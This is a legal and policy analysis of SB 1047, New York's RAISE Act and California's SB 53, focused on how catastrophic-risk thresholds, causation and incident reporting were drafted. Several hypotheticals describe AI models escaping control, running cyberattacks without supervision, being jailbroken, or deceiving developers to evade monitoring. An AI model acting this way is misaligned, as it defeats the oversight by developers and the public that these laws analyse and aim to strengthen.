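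### The August amendments

Wiener amended the bill again in August after talks with AI companies, academics and supporters of open-source software. Nathan Calvin described the changes for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*.

Some of the changes concerned causation. The June text covered harms "caused or enabled" by a model, which could include harms the model had helped with only slightly. The final text required the model to have caused or "materially enabled" the harm. It also excluded harms that the developer's own creation, storage, use or release of the model did not cause or materially enable. Calvin gave the example of a criminal who modifies a safe model to make it highly dangerous. The original developer would not be responsible if the criminal could just as easily have built a dangerous model from scratch.

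An unsigned *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* predicted that judges would often ask whether the developer's act was a "but-for cause", meaning that the harm would not have happened without it. This brought back a version of the comparison that the Assembly committee had removed in June. The February comparison was with a world in which the attacker had no covered model, whereas the but-for comparison was with a world in which this developer had not acted. If two companies released models equally good at designing a pathogen, each could argue that the attacker would otherwise have used the other's. A court might have rejected that argument, since "materially enabled" can be read more broadly than but-for causation.

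The amendments also narrowed the exclusion for public information. In June it had covered anything "otherwise publicly accessible". The final text covered only information that an ordinary person could reasonably access from a source other than a covered model. Calvin's example was a model that combines obscure virology papers into a plan for a bioweapon. Every paper might be public, but only a specialist could put them together, so the exclusion would not apply. Requiring another source addressed the Assembly committee's concern that information found online might itself have come from an advanced AI.

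The amendments removed the penalty of perjury for false certifications and dropped a planned state office, the Frontier Model Division. They also allowed civil penalties against developers for breaking the safety rules only if the violation caused harm or posed an imminent risk or threat to public safety. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) reports that Anthropic had requested the limit on enforcement before harm, and argues that this change significantly weakened the bill.

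The final text also let the attorney general sue in more cases than Brookings describes. Brookings says critical harm had to have occurred or be imminent, but a violation that caused a single death, or any harm to property, was enough for a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or up to 30% for a later violation. If that computing power cost $100 million, the limits would be $10 million and $30 million. The attorney general could also ask for an injunction before any harm occurred, although, as Calvin noted, California courts grant one only against acts that threaten irreparable injury.

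### Critical harm and reasonable care

The severity threshold therefore defined the danger that a developer had to take reasonable care to prevent, and did not set a minimum for penalties.

Under the bill, before releasing a model, a developer had to assess whether it was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm, and keep records of the tests it used. It then had to take reasonable care to put appropriate safeguards in place. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could not release the model.

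Suppose tests showed that a model could guide a novice through most of the steps of making a dangerous virus. Mass casualties would be a plausible result, so the developer would have to act, perhaps by training the model to refuse such requests and by monitoring its use. If those safeguards were easy to get around, the ban on release might apply. If the tests showed that the model was likely to help with many small, unrelated frauds, the developer would probably have no duty under the bill to prevent them, though ordinary negligence law would still apply.

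Reasonable care, the usual standard in American negligence law, is the care a reasonable person would take in the same situation. To decide whether a developer had met it, a court could consider the quality of the developer's safety protocol, how it compared with other developers' protocols, how faithfully the developer had followed it, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks, though no factor was conclusive. Until August, the bill had instead required "reasonable assurance" that the model posed no unreasonable risk. Brookings expected the change to make the standard less rigorous on safety but more legally certain, because courts have applied reasonable care for centuries.

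### Objections and replies

A business coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce called SB 1047's requirements "vague and impractical, if not technically infeasible". The chamber also argued that liability should fall on the user who intended the harm, since no developer could foresee every misuse (CalChamber, 2024).

The vagueness objection had some force. The Senate committee called the language on developers' obligations "arguably overly vague" and noted that many of the bill's definitions and standards relied on reasonableness. Wiener replied that the bill could not specify all the right safety guidance while the field was still changing, but he promised to keep working on the wording. The August amendments gave courts a more familiar standard and a list of factors, but they left "mass casualties" without a number and kept the clause on comparable severity.

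Some critics also overstated what the bill required. Researchers at Caltech called it "virtually impossible" to guarantee that no use of a model would ever cause catastrophic harm. Brookings agreed, but pointed out that the bill at the time required only reasonable assurance, which the bill expressly distinguished from full or practical certainty. The sponsors' *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?* said that the bill applied only to models costing more than $100 million, so most startups would have few or no new duties.

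The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, said SB 1047 would force developers to engage in "speculative fiction" about threats with "no basis in reality". The Senate committee answered that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had signed a 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It also quoted Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, who called the risks "very real" and the bill "very sensible".

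Such endorsements showed that the concern was not fringe, but they were not evidence that any model could cause $500 million of damage. The bill's supporters did not claim that existing models could. The Assembly committee thought it possible but unlikely that GPT-4, then among the most advanced models, could cause a critical harm. The main disagreement was about timing. Supporters wanted rules in place before a dangerous model arrived, because they thought a legislature that waited for a disaster would act too late. Opponents did not want companies to bear the cost of preparing for harms nobody had yet observed.

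### The veto

The Assembly passed the bill 48 to 16 on August 28, and the Senate approved the amended text 30 to 9 the next day, according to the encyclopedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*.

In his veto message, Newsom objected mainly to how the bill chose which models to regulate. He wrote that covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might be equally or more dangerous. The California Chamber of Commerce's coalition had made a similar point in the spring. Newsom also objected that the bill applied strict standards even to a large model's basic functions, whether or not a company used the model in a high-risk setting or for critical decisions.

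The complaint about basic functions was weaker than the one about small models. The bill required developers to assess the worst harm a model could enable, regardless of its everyday use, because an attacker could misuse a model sold mainly for customer service. But the bill excluded small models, however dangerous, as SB 53 does.

Newsom agreed that California should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. In his veto message, he did not object to the $500 million figure or to the lack of a casualty number, though Wiener's next bill, SB 53, changed the figure and added a casualty number.

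## 2025: How the figures became 100 people, then 50, and one billion dollars

SB 1047 put no number on "mass casualties". In 2025, bills in New York and California each set one, along with a dollar threshold of one billion, twice SB 1047's. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June with a casualty threshold of 100. California's SB 53 had almost the same threshold in early July, but on July 16 Senator Wiener agreed to halve it.

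### The RAISE Act as first passed

Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes sponsored the New York bill. It defined critical harm as death or serious injury to 100 or more people, or at least one billion dollars of damage to rights in money or property. A large developer's use, storage or release of a frontier model had to cause or materially enable the harm, and the harm had to come about in one of two ways:

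- through the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- through an AI model acting with no meaningful human intervention, if its conduct would have been a crime under New York's penal law had a human done it, and if that crime requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence

Much of this wording follows SB 1047, but New York left out the California bill's open-ended clause on harms of comparable severity and its separate item on cyberattacks. Without the cyberattack item, an attack could count only as a crime that a model committed on its own. If human hackers used a model to write their code and directed the attack themselves, the damage generally fell outside the definition, however large it was.

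New York also added a test for harm inflicted by an intervening person. Suppose a terrorist group uses a model to design a pathogen and kills 150 people with it. The death toll and the weapon both fit the definition. But because people released the pathogen, the harm would count only if all of these were true:

- The developer's activities were a substantial factor in the harm.
- The group's conduct was reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence of those activities.
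- The developer could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm through a different design, security measures or safety protocols.

The word "probable" made this test hard to meet. A developer may foresee that some user will eventually attempt an attack, but few releases make a successful attack probable. On a strict reading, the test would have excluded most of the weapons cases that the definition was written to cover. No court interpreted it, because New York replaced the definition in 2026, before the law took effect.

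### SB 53 at the start of July

The California Senate passed SB 53 by 37 votes to 0 on May 28, when the bill dealt mainly with whistleblowers and a planned public computing cluster called CalCompute. On July 8 Wiener amended it to require large developers to publish safety protocols and transparency reports, and to report critical safety incidents.

*SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a July 16 hearing, reproduces the text of that version. Its definition of catastrophic risk had the same structure as the enacted law's, but the casualty threshold was more than 100 people killed or seriously hurt, and the billion-dollar threshold applied to "damage to rights in money or property". The harm could arise from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", as long as it involved what the bill called a dangerous capability.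 That term covered the same help with weapons and the same loss of control as the enacted law. It was broader on cyberattacks, because assisting in one was enough, and on crimes, because it allowed limited human intervention and included any serious or violent felony.

The committee wrote that this bill and the RAISE Act "similarly define" the risks they address. Their figures differed only in that exactly 100 casualties would have met New York's threshold but not California's. The causes of harm they covered differed more. California's bill covered both hackers who used a model as an assistant and models that escaped control, and it had no test for intervening persons.

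The bills also differed in which developers they covered. The RAISE Act applied only to those that had spent at least $100 million training a model, while the July 8 version of SB 53 had no dollar threshold for coverage, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*.

### The July amendments

The committee's July analysis first describes the bill with a threshold of 100 people, then prints the amendments Wiener had agreed to, which lower it to 50. They also changed the dollar clause to "damage to, or loss of, property" and defined property as tangible or intangible. The committee approved the bill on July 16, and the Assembly amended the text the next day, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).

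The figure of 50 therefore dates from July, before the bill's large and better-known rewrite in September. Two later records support that date. The California Legislature's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a floor analysis of the September 2 version, already gives 50. When the Assembly committee reviewed the bill again on September 11, its list of important changes since its July vote did not include the casualty figure.

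### The September amendments

The Assembly amended SB 53 on September 2 and again on September 5, and the second set of amendments was extensive enough to send the bill back to committee. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) for the September 11 hearing, which has the same title as the July analysis, describes the amended bill. The harm now had to arise from "a single incident", and the words "scheme, or course of conduct" had been removed. The definition of catastrophic risk now included the list of dangerous capabilities, and a new clause excluded losses in the value of equity, such as a fall in a company's share price, from property damage.

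The September 2 floor analysis summarizes the definition without quoting it, so it does not show which of these changes came on September 2 and which on September 5. The committee called the equity clause "a recent amendment" and said the recent amendments had gone into print late the previous week, which suggests that at least that clause was added on Friday, September 5.

| Change to the definition | Date | Effect |
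|---|---|---|
| More than 100 casualties becomes more than 50 | Agreed July 16, adopted July 17 | Wider |
| "Damage to rights in money or property" becomes "damage to, or loss of, property" | Agreed July 16, adopted July 17 | Probably narrower |
| "Scheme, or course of conduct" removed | By September 5 | Narrower |
| Loss in the value of equity excluded | By September 5, probably that day | Narrower |
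| Cyberattacks count only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight | By September 5 | Narrower |
| Risks from publicly available information excluded | By September 5 | Narrower |

The Assembly passed the final text by 59 votes to 7 on September 12, and the Senate agreed to it by 29 to 8 the next day.

Official summaries did not reflect all of these changes. In September, the committee still used the July 8 phrase about rights in money to describe the dollar threshold, although the bill no longer contained that phrase. Several analyses refer to "more than 50 deaths", but every version of the bill counted serious injuries as well.

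### How the changes moved the boundary

Halving the casualty figure extended the definition to harms with 51 to 100 casualties. If a model sabotaged a chemical plant on its own and killed or badly injured 80 people, the event would have fallen below the threshold in the July 8 text but met the one in the text nine days later. The change probably matters most for harms of this kind, where the number of people at the site limits the toll. A developer can't predict an engineered pathogen's toll closely enough to distinguish 60 casualties from 110, and would probably have to treat either figure as a sign that the toll could be much higher.

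The dollar threshold stayed at $1 billion when the casualty threshold fell from 100 people to 50, so the implied amount of damage equivalent to one casualty doubled from $10 million to $20 million.

The new wording on losses is harder to assess. "Rights in money" could cover financial interests that few people would call property. Suppose a cyberattack freezes a payment network for a week. No money disappears, but businesses lose $1.2 billion because they are paid late. A right to be paid on time is arguably a right in money, so the July 8 text might have counted that loss. It is harder to argue that the loss is damage to property or loss of property, as the amended text requires. But the amendment also broadened the text in some ways. "Loss of" clearly covers theft, even when nothing is damaged, and the reference to intangible property helps to bring in data and trade secrets.

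Removing "scheme, or course of conduct" could narrow the law more than the lower casualty figure broadened it. If a group made a toxin with a model's help and poisoned 12 people in each of ten cities over a month, the 120 casualties would plainly be part of one scheme under the July 8 text and would exceed even the higher threshold of 100. Under the September text, they would count together only if a court accepted that the ten attacks were a single incident. Otherwise each attack would have 12 casualties, less than a quarter of the number required. Similarly, an extortion campaign that took $30 million from each of 40 companies would cost $1.2 billion in total, but each company's loss would be far below $1 billion if counted separately.

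The equity clause matters for attacks on large listed companies. If a company spends $300 million recovering from an attack and its market value falls by $4 billion, only the $300 million can count. Without the clause, shareholders could have argued that the fall was damage to their property. A large company's shares can lose that much in a day for unrelated reasons.

The narrower list of conduct probably excluded more than any change to how losses are counted. In July, a model only had to "assist in a cyberattack". By September, it had to carry out the attack with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". If a criminal gang used a model to find weaknesses in a power grid, then chose the targets and launched the attack itself, the July definition would have covered the attack but the September definition would not, even if the attack cost $20 billion. This change brought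 California close to New York's position on cyberattacks.

### Where the threshold gained and lost importance

Other amendments made the dollar threshold more important for reporting. The July text required developers to report any loss of control of a model that caused death, bodily injury or property damage, with no minimum amount. By September 5, this category covered only death and bodily injury, so property damage alone had to exceed a billion dollars to make an incident reportable. Under the September text, a developer would no longer have to report a model that escaped its control and destroyed $400 million worth of data without hurting anyone, unless the model had also deceived the developer in a way that showed increased catastrophic risk.

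The definition of catastrophic risk became less important for penalties. The July amendments set fines by tier. In the top tier, a knowing violation that created a material risk of death, serious physical injury or a catastrophic risk carried a fine of up to $1 million the first time and up to $10 million after that. Since a material risk of one death was enough, the 50-casualty figure made no difference to the fine, but the billion-dollar figure did, because a violation that endangered only property could reach the top tier only by meeting it. The September text replaced the tiers with a single maximum of $1 million per violation, with the amount depending on severity.

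Whistleblower protection also narrowed. The July text covered employees who reasonably believed that the company's activities posed a catastrophic risk. The September text required a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" resulting from such a risk. An employee who feared a billion-dollar theft with no physical danger to anyone would have had a good claim under the July text. Under the September text, the claim would have been doubtful unless the company had also broken one of the bill's other rules.

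### Recorded reasons for the figures

The committee did explain why the threshold should be high. It wrote that the threshold in the July 8 version "creates a regime in which only the most dire situations are captured", and connected this to advice from the working group that Governor Newsom set up after vetoing SB 1047. The group's June 2025 *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* had recommended that policymakers focus on marginal risk, meaning danger beyond what society already accepts from older technologies such as search engines.

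That advice is a reason to pay attention to new dangers, but it does not imply any particular casualty or dollar figure. A model could greatly increase the risk of an attack that kills 20 people without increasing the risk of one that kills 200. The report's advice on thresholds, as the committee quotes it, is about which developers and models to cover. It recommends ways to update the numbers and even replace the metrics, and SB 53 applied this recommendation only to the thresholds for coverage.

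None of the committee and floor analyses of SB 53 gives a reason for choosing 100 people, 50 people or one billion dollars. The July analysis discusses the amendments on transparency, coverage, incident reporting, audits and enforcement at length, but the change from 100 to 50 appears only in the amended text. By elimination, the change falls under what the committee called "clarifying, technical, and cleanup amendments", although it halved the casualty threshold.

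The same analysis discloses much more about the coverage thresholds. It notes that the threshold of 10^26 computing operations matched one in SB 1047 and was ten times the European Union's, and that Anthropic had recently mentioned the new revenue threshold of $100 million in a transparency proposal. By September 2 the revenue threshold had risen to $500 million.

Wiener did not explain at the September 11 hearing why the threshold should be 50 people. In the transcript, CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025), he goes through the recent amendments without mentioning the severity threshold. When Assemblymember Diane Dixon asked him what the worst scenario was, he named weapons of mass destruction, attacks that shut down the banking system or the electric grid, and cybercrimes that harm huge numbers of people. He also mentioned models that had encouraged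 children to kill themselves, which he called "catastrophic for that family", and said that such cases "may or may not fall into the definitions in this bill". A single suicide clearly falls outside those definitions.

The bill's supporters also wrote in general terms. In its letter, Anthropic described catastrophic risks as those that could contribute to "a mass casualty incident or substantial monetary damages", but gave no figures. The Secure AI Project, one of the sponsors, argued that the bill carried out the working group's recommendations on transparency, incident reporting and whistleblowers, but acknowledged that the group had not endorsed any specific legislation. The final Senate analysis, the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025), repeats the figures of 50 people and one billion dollars without comment.

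Opponents attacked the definition, but none proposed a different number in the letters the committee reproduced. The Chamber of Progress wrote that the definition was vague and lacked "clear and objective thresholds". That complaint was fair for words such as "foreseeable" and "material", but not for the casualty and dollar figures, which were explicit. The group also criticized a $100 million threshold for computing costs that was not in the July 8 text, so it may have been working partly from an older draft.

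The California Chamber of Commerce, writing for a coalition of trade associations, objected more precisely that listing a single incident alongside a scheme or course of conduct was contradictory and was "vastly expanding the scope of the bill". It also wanted the definition to exclude publicly available data, immaterial contributions, cyber threats, blackmail and theft by deception. By September 5, the scheme wording was gone and the bill excluded public information and some immaterial contributions. It covered cyberattacks only when a model acted without meaningful supervision, but still listed extortion and theft. In its September letter, the coalition mostly objected to other parts of the bill.

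This makes the narrowing in September easier to explain than the halving in July. The committee said the bill had been narrowed "to address opposition concerns", and Adam Billen of Encode, another sponsor, told the hearing that the last round of amendments came out of negotiations with the governor's administration and stakeholders. Nobody said who asked for the single-incident rule, but the business coalition's letter is the most likely source.

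Any account of where the figures came from has to be inference. The RAISE Act and the July 8 text of SB 53 share the figures 100 and one billion and the unusual phrase "rights in money or property", which suggests that one group of drafters borrowed from the other or that both used a common model. The dates do not show which state copied the other, if either did, because versions of SB 53 from before July already used a related term, "critical risk".

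The rise from $500 million to $1 billion fits Wiener's effort to write a narrower bill after the veto, although Newsom had not objected to the lower figure.

The change to 50 was most plausibly part of a trade. On the same day, Wiener accepted a revenue threshold that removed smaller companies from the bill and a dollar clause that was probably narrower. A lower casualty figure would have given something back to those who wanted a stronger law. It also made California's threshold stricter than the one New York had just passed. Either motive would explain a lower number, but not why it was 50 rather than 25 or 75. The analyses contain no estimate of how many people an AI-assisted attack would be likely to hurt, which could have supported a particular figure.

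## September 2025: What California's enacted definition counts

The definition of catastrophic risk that Governor Newsom signed is one long sentence followed by three exclusions. In the statute, which AGORA reproduces, a risk counts only if the answer to each of the first five questions is yes and the answer to the last is no:

1. Is the risk foreseeable and material?
2. Would the harm involve a frontier model doing one of the listed things?
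3. Would the developer's own activity materially contribute to the harm?
4. Would the harm arise from a single incident?
5. Would it kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property?
6. Does an exclusion apply?

The legislature left most of the words in these questions undefined. It told courts to construe the act "liberally" to achieve its purposes, which favors a broad reading where a word is unclear. But a court could look at the drafting history, and most of the late amendments made the definition narrower. Lawyers would probably start with other California statutes and cases that deal with similar words, though these wouldn't bind a court reading SB 53.

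### Forecasting the toll

Because the definition covers risks, developers have to compare a forecast of harm with the thresholds. An attack might hurt 10 people in 80% of cases and 200 in the other 20%. The average toll is 48, just under the threshold, but whether the definition applies depends on the chance of the 200-casualty outcome, not on the average. A developer who thought such an attack reasonably likely could hardly call that chance immaterial.

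*Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, a commentary by the legal research institute LawAI, calls catastrophic risk a "high and difficult-to-calculate bar" because AI risks are new and uncertain. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, also finds the threshold hard to prove, and asks whether it would apply to human error or a design vulnerability. The definition partly answers her question because it doesn't distinguish between malice and accident. A design flaw that lets a model escape control can count, but an engineer's mistake in trusting a model's calculations can't unless the model also did something on the definition's list.

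In negligence cases, California courts usually ask whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable, not whether the exact events were. Under that approach, a developer would not need to foresee which city or chemical plant an attack would hit.

### What the model has to do

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained in September that these kinds of conduct were on the list because each would have required expert knowledge before frontier models existed. A search engine might lead someone to information about the deadliest pathogens, but a frontier model could guide that person through making a new one.

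The list treats weapons and cyberattacks differently. For a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, expert-level help from the model is enough, even if humans plan and carry out the attack. A cyberattack counts only if the model acts without meaningful human supervision or has evaded control. LawAI says a cyberattack that a human directs is outside the definition "no matter how large the scale". If a novice makes a nerve agent with a model's help and kills 60 people, the harm is therefore of a listed kind, but it would not be if he had the model write malware and killed 60 patients by using it himself to shut down several hospitals.

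The committee's reasoning doesn't explain this difference, because a model that writes malware for an amateur also takes the place of an expert. The business coalition's request to remove cyber threats from the bill probably explains it better.

It's also unclear how much human involvement takes a cyberattack off the list. A criminal might give an AI agent a one-line order to extort money from companies, go to bed, and find in the morning that it has broken into 300 of them. On LawAI's reading, this attack is outside the definition because a human directed it. But the criminal never checked what the agent was doing after he gave the order, so he arguably provided no meaningful oversight, intervention or supervision. The wording supports that reading at least as well, and that reading would cover many attacks that humans start and then leave to a model. *More on SB 53*, a newsletter essay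 critical of the bill, lists "no meaningful human oversight" among the bill's vague standards, and cases like this one support the complaint.

Evading control does not have to involve a crime. A model that escapes its user's control and shuts down a cooling system by mistake would qualify. A jailbreak, in which a user tricks a model into ignoring its developer's safety rules, is harder to classify. The model does what its user wants but not what its developer wants, and the definition requires it to evade the control of only one of them. Still, "evading" suggests that the model itself escapes human control, rather than that a user gets it to break its developer's rules. If jailbreaks counted, the limit on human-directed cyberattacks would exclude far fewer of them, since attackers often have to get around a model's refusals first.

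### Material contribution

The developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of the model must materially contribute to the harm. Because storage is included, a company that poorly secured its model weights could contribute to an attack by someone who stole them, even if it had never released the model.

The act doesn't specify how large the contribution must be. In negligence cases, California juries ask whether something was a "substantial factor" in the harm, meaning that a reasonable person would consider it to have contributed and it was more than remote or trivial. "Materially contribute" probably means something similar. A model would easily meet that standard if it got a novice through four steps of a synthesis he had repeatedly failed, but it might not if it saved a trained chemist an afternoon of reading.

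One of the three exclusions applies the same phrase to the model itself, so harm from a model combined with other software does not count if the model did not materially contribute to it. The exclusion adds little to the main test, though it may reassure developers whose models are small components of larger products.

The coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce told the committee that outside developers routinely fine-tune models in ways that could increase risk. It asked for a statement that the original developer's duties do not extend to models that unaffiliated parties have substantially modified, but the legislature did not add one. If someone strips the safeguards from a downloadable model and uses it to design a weapon, whether the original developer contributed materially is therefore a question of degree. The contribution would be hard to call immaterial if the original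 training supplied nearly all of the model's knowledge.

### A single incident

The Assembly committee applied the single-incident rule to both casualties and property damage, as LawAI does. But the words "arising from a single incident" come directly after the property threshold, so they could be read as applying only to property, which would allow casualties from separate incidents to be added together. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025), a law firm's summary, makes this reading easy to see because it labels the casualties (a) and the property damage (b), with the single-incident wording after (b). However, the list of conduct depends on the same words, so this reading would also let any 51 deaths count, regardless of what the model had done.

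The act does not define "incident". LawAI warns that the rule might exclude even hundreds of deaths caused by one model if they happened at different times and in unconnected ways. On the most natural reading, each attack is a separate incident, even if the same people planned them all.

The full phrase, "a single incident involving a frontier model doing" one of the listed things, could also mean that the incident is the model's own conduct. If a model explained once how to make a toxin, and a group then used the toxin in ten cities, all ten poisonings would arise from one act of assistance. The drafting history counts against this reading, because the legislature had removed the words "scheme, or course of conduct". But this reading would bring back only schemes that grew out of one act by a model.

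Insurers and their customers have argued over a similar question for decades, because deductibles and payment limits often apply to each "occurrence". In *EOTT Energy v. Storebrand* (1996), a California appeals court held that hundreds of thefts of diesel fuel could be one occurrence if they were part of an organized scheme. The decision gives some support to adding harms together, but it concerned the wording and purpose of an insurance contract, and the word "single" in SB 53 points toward a stricter count.

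SB 53 also sets no time limit for the deaths or losses, unlike the nuclear criteria and China's accident rules. A pathogen could kill people over 18 months, or a radiological device could cause fatal cancers decades later, and under SB 53 the deaths in either case could still arise from one release.

### Deaths and serious injuries

The casualty threshold is "the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people", so deaths and serious injuries count equally toward one total. A total of exactly 50 does not meet it, although Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* gives the figure as "50 or more". Casualties and property damage are counted separately, so an attack that killed 50 people and destroyed exactly $1 billion of property would meet neither threshold. The victims don't have to be in California.

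The act doesn't define "serious injury", and it uses different terms elsewhere. The rules on critical safety incidents refer to "bodily injury", and the rule on 24-hour alerts refers to "serious physical injury". Courts often presume that lawmakers who use different words mean different things, so "serious injury" might include severe psychological harm because the legislature left out "bodily" and "physical". But the drafters may just have varied their wording, and a court might think that an injury listed alongside death should be physical.

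Other California laws would give different counts. The Penal Code's definition of "serious bodily injury" includes broken bones, concussion and loss of consciousness. Under the state's workplace safety law, an injury is generally serious only if it requires admission to a hospital for more than observation or tests, or involves harm such as an amputation or the loss of an eye. If a gas release made 60 people lose consciousness briefly and 20 of them were admitted to a hospital for treatment, 60 people could count as seriously injured under the Penal Code definition but only 20 under the workplace one.

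### Damage and loss

Because property can be intangible, the total can include data and software as well as buildings and machines. The act gives no method for valuing this property. A database, for example, might have cost $50 million to assemble but sell for $200 million and support $900 million of future sales.

A ransom is probably the easiest of the disputed losses to include. Money is property, and the definition's list of conduct includes extortion, which California's penal law defines partly as obtaining property from someone through force or fear. When a model extorts money without human supervision, the ransom is the property the victim has lost.

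Some recovery costs should also count. California courts often measure damage to property by the cost of repairing it or the fall in its value, whichever is lower, so the cost of restoring corrupted files is a reasonable measure of the damage to them. The cost of investigators who find nothing broken, or of better security for next time, is harder to include. California's computer crime law mentions money that owners spend checking whether an intruder damaged their data. SB 53 has no similar wording, which suggests that such costs may not count.

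It is most doubtful whether lost business counts. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), the California Supreme Court refused to let local businesses recover in negligence for income they lost after a huge gas leak at Aliso Canyon, because their losses were purely economic, without injury to people or property. If a court applied the same distinction to SB 53, sales that a company lost while its systems were down would not be a loss of property. That could matter a great deal for cyberattacks, where interrupted business can be a large part of the cost.

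One argument for counting lost business rests on section 22757.16, which excludes falls in share value from the total. If purely financial losses never counted, the legislature would not have needed to exclude this one. The Assembly committee's September analysis can be cited on either side, since its summary lists the clause among new exemptions but its comments describe it as a clause that "clarifies" the bill. The case for counting lost business seems weaker to the extent that it relies on this clause, because shares are themselves intangible property, which gave the legislature a reason to mention them that does not apply to lost sales.

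### The exclusions

SB 53 excludes risks from information that a model outputs if the information is already public in "a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model. SB 1047's exclusion was limited to information that an ordinary person could reasonably find, but SB 53 has no such limit. A recipe in a specialist journal could therefore count as public even if few people could understand it. The exclusion would not cover a plan that a model assembled from 30 journal articles, because nobody had published the plan in a similar form.

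The exclusion covers only information. If a model acting without supervision uses a well-known software flaw to attack a power company, the attack can still count because the harm comes from the model's conduct.

The definition also excludes lawful activity of the federal government. Luskin objects that such activity can be dangerous, citing atomic bomb tests in Nevada that killed people and damaged the health of others. Under SB 53, a specialist at an AI company who feared a similar danger from a lawful government project could not claim protection on the ground of catastrophic risk. But a developer that sells a model to the military must still consider risks from its other customers. Under a separate provision, the act does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between the developer and a federal agency.

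### Four invented cases

In these examples, assume that the developer could foresee the event, the risk was material, the developer's work materially contributed to the event, and no exclusion for public information or federal activity applies.

In a hypothetical case, an AI agent escapes its operator's control at a water treatment plant and releases chlorine gas. Nobody dies, but 51 people suffer lasting lung damage. California's definition treats the risk of this event as catastrophic because it counts serious injuries the same as deaths. If one of the 51 people had only mild irritation, the total would be 50 and the event would not meet the threshold.

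If a group used expert-level help from a model to make a nerve agent, then released it in two railway stations and killed 30 people in each, the total of 60 would meet the threshold only if both releases belonged to one incident. A court might well treat them as one incident if they happened minutes apart. People usually describe the 1995 sarin attack in Tokyo as one attack, although the attackers released the gas on five subway trains. Releases three weeks apart would probably be separate incidents, unless the court treated the model's help as the incident. The distinction might not matter in practice, because serious injuries also count. If each release also seriously injured 21 people, each would have 51 casualties and meet the threshold alone.

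A model acting without human supervision attacks a retailer, destroying data worth $900 million and causing another $600 million in lost business while the retailer's systems are down. Of the $1.5 billion total, only the $900 million is clearly damage to property. To exceed the $1 billion threshold, more than $100 million of the lost business would also have to count, and under the distinction in the gas leak case, none of it would. If the retailer could rebuild the data for $200 million, that might be the proper measure of the damage instead of $900 million. If the $900 million valuation already reflects sales that the data would have supported, adding the lost business could count some of the same income twice.

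If a model broke into a large company's systems without supervision and news of the attack reduced the value of the company's shares by $2 billion, none of that loss would count, because the act excludes lost equity value. If the model instead stole $2 billion worth of shares from brokerage accounts, the owners would lose the shares themselves, and the risk could meet the threshold. The act does not define "equity", which leaves some doubt about falls in the price of bonds or cryptocurrency. Those losses would count only if a lower market price is itself damage to property, which is doubtful.

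### The four kinds of critical safety incident

The act defines "critical safety incident" twice, once for the developer's duty to report and once for whistleblowers. The two definitions are in different California codes and are not identical.

| Event | Business and Professions Code (reporting) | Labor Code (whistleblowers) |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to, modification of, or removal of model weights | Must result in death or bodily injury | Must result in death, bodily injury, or damage to or loss of property, with no minimum amount |
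| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized | Included | Included |
| Loss of control of a model | Must cause death or bodily injury | Must cause death or bodily injury |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to produce that behavior | Must show materially increased catastrophic risk; no harm needed | Must show materially increased catastrophic risk; no harm needed |
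| Models covered | Frontier models | Foundation models, with no minimum computing power |

*What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, an online summary from just after the signing, points out that the late amendments limited incidents involving stolen weights, like those involving loss of control, to cases of death or bodily injury. A theft of weights that hurts nobody therefore doesn't count as this kind of incident for reporting purposes. This is a large gap because a stolen model may be used dangerously months after the theft, when the developer can no longer control it.

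The wording on harm from a materialized catastrophic risk is ambiguous. Suppose a model helps a group make enough nerve agent to kill 200 people, but the device works badly and kills 12. On a strict reading, the catastrophic risk has not materialized, because it was a risk of more than 50 casualties and only 12 occurred. On a looser reading, the foreseeable attack happened and caused harm, so the developer must report it. The looser reading better fits the purpose of incident reporting, since a failed attack can reveal as much about a model as a successful one, but the strict reading follows the definition more closely.

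The strict reading also makes the 15-day reporting deadline hard to apply, because an epidemic might take months to injure more than 50 people. The business coalition complained that a developer may not know all the facts within 15 days, and the act partly addresses this by letting the developer amend its report later. The act does not specify whether the 15 days begin when the developer learns of the attack or when it learns that the toll has passed 50.

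The report gives the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a brief description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. Members of the public can also report incidents to the Office of Emergency Services. The office must review reports from developers but may choose whether to review those from the public. From 2027 it must publish a yearly summary without identifying details.

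### The wider wording for whistleblowers

The Labor Code definition matters mainly because the special protection covers only employees who deal with the risk of critical safety incidents. Since those incidents include weight thefts that cause any loss of property, LawAI argues that a broad reading could cover anyone who works on information security. A narrow reading might cover only part of a company's safety team.

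The wider wording expands who may report more than it expands what they may report. Their reports must still concern either a danger to the public from a catastrophic risk or a breach of the act. Suppose thieves take a model's weights and cause $400 million of property damage, but nobody is hurt. A security engineer may be a covered employee because preventing such thefts is her job. But the company did not have to report the theft under the category for stolen weights, so its failure to do so would not in itself be a violation she could disclose.

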